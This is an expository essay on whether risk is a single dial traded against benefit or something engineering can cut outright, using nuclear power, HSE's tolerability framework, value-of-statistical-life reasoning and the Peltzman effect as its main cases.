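# Is risk a single dial? Cutting risk by engineering versus trading safety against progress, and the case of nuclear power

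## What it means to treat risk as a single dial

Anyone who builds or regulates a dangerous technology has to decide how much danger to accept. One view treats this decision as a dial that raises or lowers benefit and risk together, so the task is to find the right setting. Many engineers hold instead that redesign can often remove most of the risk while preserving or even increasing the benefit, in which case searching for the right setting is a distraction. Nuclear power is a good test of the two views because its benefit is large, its worst accidents are rare but severe, and people have argued about how to balance benefit against risk since the 1950s.

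A metal-stamping press shows the disagreement on a smaller scale. Its falling ram shapes sheet steel and now and then crushes a hand. One manager asks how many injuries the output justifies. She knows that the press hurts fewer people when it runs slowly, so she looks for the speed at which extra parts stop being worth the extra injuries. Another manager asks why a hand is ever under the ram. He wants two start buttons, far enough apart that the operator must have a hand on each before the ram will fall. If this works, the press can run at full speed, and her calculation, though correct for the old design, is unnecessary. But if the buttons slow the work, or operators tape one of them down, she still has to choose a speed.

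The single-dial assumption is that one setting governs both safety and benefit, so more of one always means less of the other. If the first manager never asks the second question, she behaves as though she believed this. She may not believe it, and perhaps she just has a shift to run tomorrow and no new buttons.

### Risk, expected harm and what is left over

In ordinary speech a risk is anything bad that might happen. Engineers want a quantity they can compare, so they usually define risk as expected harm, which is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its size, added up over all the outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), this sense of the word entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study, the US government's 1975 calculation of the odds of reactor accidents, and is now the standard technical meaning in many fields. The figure normally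 covers one year, as in TU Delft's engineering textbook *Definition of Risk*. For example, a yearly chance of 1 in 100 of losing €1 million is an expected harm of €10,000 a year.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, object that one number is not enough to describe risk. They define risk as the whole list of scenarios, each with its probability and its damage, and draw the list as a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. For example, one design might have a yearly 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills ten people, and another a yearly 1-in-1,000,000 chance of an accident that kills ten thousand. Expected harm is 0.01 deaths per year for both, but hardly anyone would be indifferent between them. The curves of two designs can also cross, and then neither design is simply the safer one. This makes it hard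 to treat risk as a dial, because a dial requires safety to be a single quantity. Kaplan and Garrick allow that an analyst can reduce a curve to one number by weighting each level of damage, but only by losing a lot of information. Expected harm is adequate for a first comparison, provided the size of the worst accident is also considered.

They also distinguish a risk from a hazard, which is the source of the danger. The ocean is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk, and crossing it on the liner *Queen Elizabeth* is a small one. On their account, more safeguards can make a risk as small as anyone likes, but never zero.

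Residual risk is the risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer describes how mature industries use this idea (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on dangers from advanced AI). Managers see an estimate of the risk if nobody does anything, a list of proposed measures, and an estimate of the risk after those measures. The second estimate is the residual risk, and the difference between the two is how much the measures are expected to reduce the risk.

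### Two invented power plants

The numbers in this example are made up. Plant A sells $400 million of electricity a year at full power and has a yearly accident risk of 1 in 10,000. Its owner can cut that to 1 in 100,000, but only by giving up a tenth of the output. Plant B is a redesign with a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 at full output. An accident at either plant would cost $100 billion, counting deaths, evacuation and lost land.

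| | Electricity sold per year | Accident risk per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A, full power | $400 million | 1 in 10,000 | $10 million |
| Plant A, nine-tenths power | $360 million | 1 in 100,000 | $1 million |
| Plant B, full power | $400 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.1 million |

Suppose at first that only Plant A exists. Running it at nine-tenths power sacrifices $40 million of electricity a year to avoid $9 million of expected harm, so on these figures the owner should run it flat out. A critic who thinks an accident would cost more than about $440 billion should want the power cut. The two of them disagree about one number, and the dial describes their quarrel perfectly well. (They should also ask what replaces the missing tenth. If it is coal, the smoke belongs in the calculation. Kaplan and Garrick make the general point that every alternative to a reactor,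 including doing nothing, has a risk of its own.)

Plant B settles the disagreement because it delivers as much electricity as Plant A ever did and, however bad an accident would be, causes less expected harm than Plant A at its most cautious.

The frontier is the set of combinations of safety and benefit where, with present knowledge, nobody can increase one without giving up some of the other. While Plant A is the only design, both of its settings lie on the frontier, and an owner who cuts the power moves along it. The engineers who invent Plant B move the frontier. A third case, probably very common, is a plant that lacks some cheap, well-known safeguard and so was never on the frontier. Its owner can make it safer for almost nothing, without any new invention. The picture of a dial is accurate only for someone already on the frontier, and only over a period too short for anyone to move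 it.

Moving the frontier takes money and time. Suppose Plant B takes ten years and $1 billion to design, test and license. It avoids $9.9 million of expected harm a year compared with Plant A at full power, or just under $600 million over a sixty-year working life. The redesign therefore costs more than it saves if the owner builds only one plant. If the owner builds ten, it costs $100 million per plant and saves almost six times that, though interest reduces the return. During the ten years of development, either Plant A runs, with about a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident before its replacement is ready, or customers have to find $4 billion worth of electricity elsewhere.

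So the buyer still has to weigh safety against cost when deciding whether to pay for the redesign. Kaplan and Garrick would tell the buyer how much more one design costs than the other and ask, "Is it worth it to you?" They add that the same money might reduce risk more if spent elsewhere, such as on car safety or drinking water.

### Three different dials

Plant A's power level is a dial in the narrowest sense, a setting on one technology that trades benefit against safety. The strictness of a regulator's standard is different, though people often talk as if the two moved together. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, adopted safety goals in 1986. One of them, as given in NRC's *Reactor Risk*, is that a normally operating plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer that its neighbours face from all other causes.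 A stricter commission could set the limit at 0.01%. How much electricity would be lost as a result depends on the plants. If the goal covered accidents in the same way, a tighter limit might force the owner of Plant A to cut power but require no change at Plant B.

Strictness can also have more than one part. US rules set a legal maximum dose of radiation and require exposure below it to be kept "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that the NRC proposed in July 2026 to drop the ALARA requirement and keep the maximum.

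In the broadest version of the single dial, a country has one general attitude to new technology, and permission for reactors, drugs, houses and software becomes easier or harder to get as that attitude changes. Someone who believes this will suspect that a call for caution about any one technology will end up slowing all of them.

A person can consistently reject one of these dials and accept another. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology at Roots of Progress, writes there that "we have stunted nuclear power" in the name of safety, a complaint about misplaced strictness. In his Roots of Progress newsletter, he nonetheless tells a reader that the choice between "safetyism" and its opposite is a false dichotomy, and he praises containment buildings and other work on reactor safety. He rejects the society-wide dial but thinks people can be too cautious about a particular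 technology. Conversely, a politician might accept that engineers can make a given reactor safer at no loss, and still think that voters can only ever tell a government to go faster or slower.

### How much engineering can promise

The weaker claim for redesign is that it can often reduce risk greatly without any loss of benefit. The stronger claim is that engineers can bring a risk so near to zero that nobody needs to weigh it.

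People who favor weighing risks against benefits have no reason to reject the weak form. Kaplan and Garrick tell decision-makers to pick the option with the best mix of cost, benefit and risk, and they also say that a risk worth taking for its benefits becomes unacceptable if the same benefit is available another way with less risk. They say the same of any risk that someone could reduce at small cost. This is the second manager's point about the press, and it is compatible with the first manager's method. The remaining questions are empirical: how often such redesigns exist, what they cost, and whether people busy choosing a setting remember to look for them.

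The strong form is more ambitious, and its best case is what safety engineers call inherent safety, where the designer removes the hazard instead of guarding against it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a factory that uses flammable materials can install extinguishers and keep sparks away, or it can switch to materials that do not burn. Switching leaves no fire risk from those materials to weigh, though the substitutes may have dangers of their own.

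When a hazard can't be removed, whether its risk counts as "near zero" depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. The reliability engineer writing for MIRI puts the highest yearly risk that well-run US oil and gas companies routinely accept from a single source at very roughly a 1-in-10,000 chance of one death, about the average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash. The same chance of poisoning a nearby city would be far worse. As an extreme case, the essay cites the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the first atomic bomb and resolved to leave the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere came out above 3 in 1,000,000.

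Plant B supports a reasonable version of the strong form's claim that no weighing is needed. If its owner could cut the risk from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000,000 by giving up a tenth of the output, the owner would lose $40 million a year to avoid $90,000 of expected harm. An accident would have to cost about $44 trillion to justify that trade. The owner could still weigh the two, but the answer is so lopsided that it would take little time. This conclusion depends entirely on the 1-in-1,000,000 figure being right.

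### What a reactor does, and why it can melt

A nuclear power station boils water to make steam, as a coal station does, but its heat comes from splitting uranium atoms, a process called fission. Each split also releases neutrons, which split more atoms and keep the chain reaction going. Control rods absorb neutrons, so inserting them stops the reaction. According to the NRC's *Reactor Concepts (R-100) Training Course* (2017), a commercial reactor will not explode like a nuclear bomb because only about 3.5% to 5% of its uranium is the easily split kind, far less than in a weapon.

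A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction has stopped, because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and give off heat as they decay. *Decay Heat* (1992), a U.S. Department of Energy training handbook, puts this heat at roughly 7% of the reactor's operating power at first. It may drop to about 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day, then falls much more slowly and is still significant weeks or months later. A station that sells 1,000 megawatts of electricity makes about 3,000 megawatts of heat, so a day after shutdown it still produces around 30 megawatts, which operators cannot switch off. If nothing carries the heat away, the fuel overheats and melts. This is called a core melt, or more broadly "core damage", and it happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979.

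Three barriers stand between the radioactive fragments and the public. The first is the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel pellets. The second, around the cladding, is the cooling system, a steel vessel and pipes through which water flows to collect the heat. The third is the containment building, which is meant to hold the radioactive material if the other two fail. The barriers are not fully independent, because a long loss of cooling overheats the cladding and can then threaten the vessel and the building too.

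Both factory managers' approaches apply here. Decay heat depends on how hard the reactor has been running, so a plant that operates at lower power has less heat to remove in an emergency. Operating power is therefore a real dial, though cutting it by a tenth won't necessarily cut risk tenfold, as it does for Plant A. Designers can also change how the heat is removed. In many reactors, natural circulation, in which hot water rises and cooler water sinks to replace it, can carry decay heat from the core to a heat exchanger. But designers of a fission reactor cannot replace the hazard with something harmless, as the factory could with its inflammable materials, because the fission that produces the heat also produces the radioactive fragments.

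Arguments about the harm from those fragments use two units of radiation dose. The rem, the American unit, measures the energy that radiation deposits in the body, multiplied by a factor for the type of radiation, because some types do more damage than others for the same energy. The sievert, the international unit, equals 100 rem, so 1 rem is 10 millisieverts, according to NRC's *Rem (roentgen equivalent man)*. NRC's *Dose (radiation)* puts the average dose in the United States at about 0.62 rem (6.2 millisieverts) a year, half of it from natural sources such as radon and nearly all the rest from medical scans and treatment. The legal maximum for someone who works with nuclear material is 5 rem (50 millisieverts) a year. The amount of harm from doses in this range is disputed, and much of the cost of radiation protection depends on whether cancer risk stays proportional to dose even at the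 lowest doses, as the linear no-threshold model (LNT) assumes.

### Two claims about nuclear power

The complaint that people ruined nuclear power by treating its safety as a dial can mean two things, and they call for different evidence.

The first is a claim that regulators had one control, the strictness of their requirements, and kept turning it up. *Nuclear Power Regulation*, a 1987 critique from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, comes close to this. It describes how the government wrote basic industry codes into federal regulations and endorsed many others as guidance, some only with changes, which nearly always made them stricter. As a result, according to the critique, builders often had to make individual parts "as safe as existing knowledge permits". It adds that, as any engineering manager knows, the elements of a design compete and a project can rarely optimise all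 of them at once. If that is right, applying strict requirements part by part can raise the price of a plant without making the whole plant correspondingly safer. The Cato Institute is a committed opponent of regulation, though, so its complaint needs checking against what the regulators did.

The second version is that supporters and critics of nuclear power both assumed more safety had to mean less electricity or more expensive electricity, so few of them pushed for reactors that would avoid this tradeoff. If this is true, more lenient regulators would not have solved the problem, because solving it required a better reactor and someone willing to pay for it.

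One dispute from the 1970s bears on both. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader asked the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, to shut down twenty plants or make them run at reduced power because he said its interim criteria for emergency cooling were inadequate. The commission refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in May 1975, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). Nader was trying to reduce risk by reducing power, but this is only weak evidence that he saw no other remedy. Someone who hoped for a better cooling system in five years might still want less power until then.

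The later history of the emergency-cooling rule fits the claim about regulators less well. The rule's limits on fuel temperature and other quantities also restricted how much power a plant could produce. In a draft on relaxing those limits, the NRC estimated that the change would allow extra electricity worth several hundred million dollars a year with no loss to public health and safety. It could make that estimate because it had spent more than $700 million on research into how emergency cooling performs, and it thought the Department of Energy, industry and foreign researchers had together spent about as much again. The research had shown that part of the apparent tradeoff between power and safety did not exist. A regulator that funds research on that scale can do more than change how strict its rules are, so the claim is false in its most literal form. But the research was on existing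 reactors, which leaves open whether anyone put as much effort into finding a different kind.

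## The case for weighing risk against benefit

The argument for weighing risk against benefit starts with the resources that safety measures use, such as money, skilled labour or output that the owner gives up. The NRC's cooling research used such resources, as does every guard rail, inspection and spare pump. These resources have other uses, some of which save lives. Each further cut in a plant's risk tends to cost more than the last, because sensible owners take the cheap and effective measures first. So beyond some point, more safety in one plant means fewer lives saved elsewhere, and someone has to decide where that point is.

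Safety competes with other aims, though slogans often imply otherwise. In *Safety first!*, a blog post about software companies, Lorin proposes a test for any company that uses that slogan: any engineer may extend any deadline to work more safely, and nobody may ask why afterwards. Lorin concedes that no organisation could function this way, and concludes that safety is always one aim among several.

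It is less obvious that money spent on safety would otherwise save lives. Money that a railway doesn't spend on signals may simply go to its shareholders. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, explains how it makes decisions in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). When it considers whether a railway should invest in a safety measure, it does not ask whether the National Health Service could do more with the money, because that is a question for the government. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought the money would save some lives wherever it went, since richer people eat better, live in safer neighbourhoods and see doctors more often. He concluded that a safety rule should at least save more people than it kills, according to *Risks in the Modern World*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that opposes much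 regulation. The effect is plausible, but spread so thinly that nobody can identify the people it saves.

Some safety measures endanger people more directly. HSE warns that banning one solvent can lead factories to use a more dangerous one, and that a fan that clears the air in a workshop can blow the fumes over the neighbours. In later guidance, HSE (2025) describes a site that stores less of a hazardous substance by having road tankers deliver it as needed. This makes the site safer but adds risk for people along the road, which HSE tells the owner to subtract from the benefit.

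Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990), in *Risk Within Reason*, argue that society misdirects its safety efforts. They think people overreact to unlikely but vivid dangers, such as traces of carcinogens, and to new technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, but do too little about cars and diet. They also expect overspending whenever the people protected do not share the cost. If they are right, shifting effort to the neglected risks could save lives at no extra cost.

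### Where to stop

The usual rule is to reduce risk until the marginal cost of reducing it further equals the marginal harm avoided. To derive this, let *s* be yearly spending on safety, *D*(*s*) the expected number of deaths a year at that spending, and *V* the value of preventing one death. The total burden is *s* + *V* × *D*(*s*). Spending one more dollar on safety adds a dollar to the first term and lowers the second by *V* times the fall in expected deaths. The owner should keep spending while the reduction in the second term exceeds a dollar and stop when it equals a dollar.

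Economists call *V* the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation defines it as the amount people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current figure for analyses with a base year of 2025.

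Suppose a company has 10,000 workers and expects one death a year. It can add four measures in order, at these invented prices:

| Measure added | Yearly cost | Expected deaths per year afterwards | Cost per death prevented | Total spending plus value of remaining deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1.00 | n/a | $14.2 million |
| Machine guards | $1 million | 0.50 | $2 million | $8.1 million |
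| Automatic cut-offs | $2 million | 0.25 | $8 million | $6.55 million |
| Remote handling | $3 million | 0.10 | $20 million | $7.42 million |
| A duplicate of every safety system | $5 million | 0.05 | $100 million | $11.71 million |

The company should buy the guards and the cut-offs and then stop, which would leave each worker with a yearly risk of 1 in 40,000. Remote handling would prevent another 0.15 deaths a year for $3 million. Spent on guards at other factories, at $2 million per death prevented, the same money would prevent 1.5. But this comparison matters only if someone would buy those guards. The $14.2 million threshold does not depend on that, because it is based on what people would pay for their own safety. The claim that excessive spending on safety leads to deaths elsewhere is therefore separate from the marginal-cost rule, and harder to establish.

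The stopping point also depends on technology. If engineers cut the price of remote handling to $2 million, it would cost about $13.3 million per death prevented, and the company should buy it. Followed properly, the rule therefore gives a reason to look for cheaper safety measures. Its weakness is that the table can include only measures somebody has already thought of.

*V* itself is partly a matter of choice, since no measurement could settle, for example, whether a child's life should count double. The US Department of Transportation used $9.1 million for 2012 and has since raised the figure in line with prices and real incomes. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million, a figure taken from the appraisal of road schemes, but thought higher values appropriate for risks that people especially dislike. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in 2024 to value children's lives at twice the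 adult rate, then returned to a single value for all ages in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* (2026).

### Reading acceptable risk from history

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, published in *Science* in 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using people's existing behavior to estimate how much risk they accept. He assumed that society had reached acceptable balances of benefit and cost through trial, error and correction. If so, accident statistics reflect those balances. Starr estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for a range of activities and compared them with the estimated benefits in dollars. For a voluntary activity such as hunting or private flying, he took the benefit to be what a participant spends on it. For involuntary exposure, such as to the risks of electricity supply, he used the technology's contribution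 to a person's income.

Starr found that people seemed to accept voluntary risks roughly a thousand times greater than involuntary ones. The risk they accepted also seemed to rise with about the cube of the benefit, so they would take eight times the risk for twice the benefit. They seemed to use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for what they would tolerate. Applying this approach to nuclear power, Starr concluded that designers would aim, for economic reasons alone, for a risk far below the one society already accepted from power stations. So even at the start of this literature, a leading advocate of weighing risk against benefit did not expect the approach to produce dangerous reactors.

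The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues replied that past acceptance does not show that a risk was acceptable. A death rate reflects what people put up with, given what they knew and the alternatives they had. A miner in a town with one employer has not endorsed the mine's safety record, and a smoker who has never heard that smoking causes cancer has not agreed to that risk. In a 1978 survey, Fischhoff and his colleagues asked people directly about thirty activities and technologies, and respondents judged many of the existing risks too high. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975), a re-examination of Starr's relationships, also treats surveys as another way to discover what risks a society will accept.

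The voluntary-involuntary gap is also in doubt. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, question whether people object to involuntariness itself, since involuntary risks are often also the ones that could kill many people at once. Starr recognized such problems and noted that authorities and dogma can influence what the public accepts. But his method is particularly weak when better designs are possible. If people tolerated the first section's Plant A while nobody sold Plant B, we can't infer from their tolerance how much risk they would accept once Plant B was available.

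### The safety that comes from trying things

Regulators can also lose information by being cautious. Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), argues that taking risks makes life safer, because people learn which things are dangerous, and how to improve them, mostly by using them and making mistakes. He contrasts trial and error with what he calls trial without error, in which nobody may try anything until they can show it will do no harm. A regulator who insists on this prevents some accidents, but also prevents people from learning from them. Old hazards then last longer because the technologies that could replace them are never tried.

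Contemporary Thinkers' *Aaron Wildavsky* summarises two of Wildavsky's examples. Banning a chemical with very low toxicity and a long record of use may lead people to use a substitute they understand much less well. A government that requires everyone to follow today's safest practice makes it hard to discover a safer one.

Wildavsky's argument supports accepting some risk, but it fits poorly with the idea of a dial. He wants people to accept a risk now so that they can have both more benefit and less risk later, which a dial would never allow. In the terms of the first section, trials are one way people move the frontier.

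People can learn from errors only if they notice and survive them. Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm in advance, though he thought it was usually better to become good at recovering from mistakes. Four days after the accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979) wrote in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, that the breakdown did not refute his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". Engineers can learn from a melted core inside an intact containment building. They could also learn from a release that forces a city to evacuate, but few people would accept such an accident as a way to learn.

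### Drivers who spend safety on speed

When engineers make a machine safer, its users may take more risks with it. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1975) studied the rules that the US government imposed on new cars in the 1960s. He used earlier trends in road deaths and economic and other variables to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. His evidence was broadly consistent with drivers taking more risks after the rules came in. He concluded that extra deaths among pedestrians and others outside cars had offset the gain for people inside them.

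Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) set out the theory in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*. A driver wants both safety and what they call driving intensity, which includes speeding and following closely. An airbag lowers the danger at any given speed, so driving faster adds less risk than it did before. The driver may keep the old speed and gain all the extra safety, speed up until the risk is back where it was, or do something in between. A driver could even end up less safe than before. Theory alone does not determine which will happen. The idea is older than Peltzman. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) quotes a prediction from the 1930s that better brakes would not make driving any safer, because drivers would learn the new stopping distance and leave themselves the same relative margin.

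Later researchers mostly disagree with Peltzman about the size of the effect. *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited several studies in which seat belts and the new car designs substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but much less than the direct benefit of the devices. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1992), however, concluded that the effect was large enough to matter, though its estimate was imprecise.

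Any of these studies that relies on totals for a whole country or state could overstate the benefit of new safety devices, because careful drivers may be the first to buy cars that have them. Winston and colleagues avoided this problem by following individual drivers. From 1992 to 1996 they tracked 1,307 drivers in Washington State, 271 of whom switched to a car with an airbag. Safety-conscious drivers were indeed more likely to buy airbags and antilock brakes, but neither device had a statistically significant effect on accidents or injuries. The researchers inferred that drivers had traded the added safety for quicker trips.

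That inference seems too strong. They had no data on how fast anyone drove, and only 16 accidents in their original sample caused evident injury or worse. Government engineers had expected early airbags to cut the chance of injury by about 20%. With so few serious accidents, a study could easily miss an effect of that size.

Racing gives clearer examples, since drivers know exactly what their cars can do and have a strong reason to use it. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. In the American NASCAR series, a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but accidents per race rose, according to research quoted in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. The change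 in NASCAR drivers' behavior offset some of the safety gain, but most of it remained.

Drivers on ordinary roads seem rarely to give up the whole safety gain, though how much they do give up is uncertain. A quicker trip is also a benefit, so the exchange may be good for the driver, though not for the pedestrian. Similarly, a power station owner could use better knowledge of emergency cooling to run a reactor at higher power, taking part of the safety improvement as electricity. Anyone who invents a safer machine needs to ask what its users could do with the extra safety margin, and whether anyone will stop them.

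### A ceiling with weighing underneath

A regulator can weigh costs and benefits and still put an upper limit on risk. Britain's best-known scheme of this kind began with nuclear power. After an inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power stations. HSE produced the first version of its tolerability-of-risk framework in February 1988, and by 2001 had extended it to all the industries it regulated.

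HSE built the framework from three approaches that regulators had used separately. One guarantees everybody a minimum level of protection, another compares costs with benefits, and a third requires the best available technology. HSE saw a fault in each. Guaranteed protection can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases at great expense. Cost-benefit comparison puts no upper limit on the risk that a person may have to bear. And a strict technology rule would make furniture manufacturers keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory. The combined scheme divides risks into three regions:

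| Region | Yearly risk of death to one person | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop the activity, whatever its benefits, except in special circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between these limits and 1 in 1,000,000 | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Usually nothing further, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

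HSE proposes a separate limit for disasters, under which an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The numbers are guidelines, and HSE admits that the upper limits on individual risk "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the average construction worker in Britain had a 1-in-21,438 chance of dying at work, far below the upper limit of 1 in 1,000.

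Most of the weighing therefore happens in the middle region, where "reasonably practicable" is a legal test. The leading case, as HSE explains, is *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that the owner must weigh the risk against the measures needed to remove it, and may refuse a measure only if its cost is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. According to the UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the nuclear industry has interpreted this to mean that, at the upper benchmark, an owner may refuse a measure only if it costs more than ten times its benefit. At the lower benchmark, the cost need only exceed the benefit.

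At a hypothetical site, 100 workers each face a 1 in 1,000 risk of death a year. Halving that risk prevents 0.05 expected deaths a year, worth £50,000 at HSE's 2001 value of £1 million per death. With a factor of ten, the owner must be willing to pay up to £500,000 a year for it. If each worker's risk is instead 1 in 1,000,000, halving it is worth £50 a year, and with a factor of one the owner need pay no more than that. The maximum required spending is 10,000 times lower because the risk is 1,000 times lower and the factor is 10 times lower.

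HSE's scheme has more than one dial, because the authorities can change the ceiling on risk and the price they put on a life independently. Lowering the ceiling for workers from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000 would require no new precautions for the average construction worker, while doubling the value of a prevented death could require many. With a single dial, a big enough benefit would also justify any risk, but under HSE's scheme more benefit does not normally entitle an owner to expose a worker to a risk above the ceiling.

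The scheme can also take account of engineering progress. HSE expects owners to follow established good practice as a minimum, and it updates that standard as technology improves. British pottery glazes once contained raw lead compounds that poisoned many workers. Manufacturers learned to use less lead, or to fuse it into a glass that the body absorbs much less easily. These glazes became normal practice, and the law then banned the old ones. Potters could keep making glazed pottery, and nobody had to decide how much lead poisoning to accept in exchange.

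In practice, a hybrid can still turn into something like a dial. Inspectors were supposed to use the lower benchmark to decide when to stop pressing for improvements, but the UK government review found that both regulators and companies treat it as a target. Its radiation example starts from the 1-in-1,000,000 benchmark, which corresponds to 0.02 millisieverts a year if the chance of fatal cancer rises by 5% per sievert, as the linear no-threshold model implies. People in the UK receive an average of about 2.7 millisieverts a year, more than a hundred times as much. Once everyone aims for the lower benchmark, the ceiling hardly matters, and people are again arguing about whether to tighten or loosen one number.

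In March 2026 ministers told the UK Parliament that they would convene an independent panel to review how regulators and industry interpret the framework. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's nuclear regulator, has consulted on new safety principles, and 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final version. Two critics of the reforms, Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex, argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the government is playing down safety risks, denying any trade-offs, and failing to compare nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. If they are right about the last point, the government has not weighed nuclear power's risks and benefits as it asks others to.

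### What the sum leaves out

Total expected harm doesn't show who suffers it. One person with a 1-in-10 yearly chance of dying adds 0.1 expected deaths a year, and so do 100,000 people with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance each. The marginal-cost rule gives no reason to prefer either. Most people would strongly prefer the second, which is the only one HSE's ceiling allows.

The people who benefit may also be different from the people at risk. A reactor's neighbours bear most of the danger from an accident, while its electricity goes to a whole region. Economists sometimes answer that a project is worthwhile if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, but the winners may never do so. Linnerooth-Bayer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, discusses Zeckhauser and Viscusi's complaint that officials overreact to unlikely disasters, and also considers fairness and citizens' own choices.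 Someone who wants a chemical plant held to a stricter standard than a car may understand the probabilities but think the plant's owner has no right to endanger her for profit.

This is partly a matter of consent. A value of $14.2 million per life reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks to themselves, but they may not agree to let somebody else impose those risks for the same money. HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, and it describes the public as having the risk "imposed on them". HSE also recounts that after four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for commercial adventure activities. The historical risk of death was low, but the public expected a very high standard of care from organisations that take charge of young people. Consent cannot be the whole test either, because no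 electricity grid has the agreement of everyone it endangers. If each neighbour had a veto, both coal stations and reactors would close.

Irreversible loss causes a different problem, because the calculation can go wrong if it leaves out future years. Suppose an activity yields $1 billion a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending permanently. A precaution would reduce that chance to 0.1% but cut output by a tenth. Someone who counts only the current year's output would reject the precaution, because it costs $100 million and avoids only $9 million of expected loss. But without it, the activity lasts 100 years on average and yields about $100 billion. With it, the activity lasts 1,000 years on average and yields about $900 billion, even with the smaller annual output. Ignoring interest, the precaution is well worth taking.

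An analyst can include permanent loss in the calculation by counting everything that would be lost with it. The answer depends heavily on a small probability that may be impossible to measure, and on how much the analyst thinks the distant future matters. The same difficulty arises in economic models of AI and human extinction. People also can't correct a mistake about permanent loss by trial and error. HSE responds by demanding stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially when the harm would be irreversible or would fall on future generations. When it can't estimate the likelihood with any confidence, it may give more weight to how bad the outcome would be.

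## The case for cutting risk by engineering

A company that follows the marginal-cost rule chooses among the safety measures it knows about, and engineers can give it better ones. Accidents have particular causes, such as a worn cable or a pilot who can't see the mountain, and someone who knows the cause can often remove it or put a barrier in its way. If several barriers against the same accident fail independently, each one adds to the cost but divides the remaining risk. For example, if each barrier costs $1 million and stops 99 accidents in 100, three of them cost $3 million and divide the risk by a million.

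This can be true even though each further cut in a plant's risk tends to cost more than the last. Imagine a plant that would kill 100 people a year with no barriers. The first barrier prevents 99 deaths a year, the second 0.99 and the third 0.0099. An engineer who counts in factors rates all three equally, because each cuts the remaining risk 100-fold, while an economist who counts deaths values each at a hundredth of the one before. At $14.2 million per death prevented, the first is worth about $1.4 billion a year, the second $14 million and the third $140,000. If each costs $1 million a year, an owner who weighs costs against benefits buys two and stops, which still leaves the risk 10,000 times lower than it was with no barriers.

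### Safety as a kind of progress

Jason Crawford, the writer who blames excessive caution for stunting nuclear power, treats safety as one way technology improves, alongside speed, cost and power. Inventors designed the locomotive air brake and the sprinkler system mainly for safety, and he counts both as progress. He concedes that safety can conflict with speed or cost, but only when existing technology offers no way to improve one without worsening another, and he argues that new technology can make it possible to improve both. His example is the light bulb, which was brighter and more convenient than an oil or gas lamp and also less likely to start a fire.

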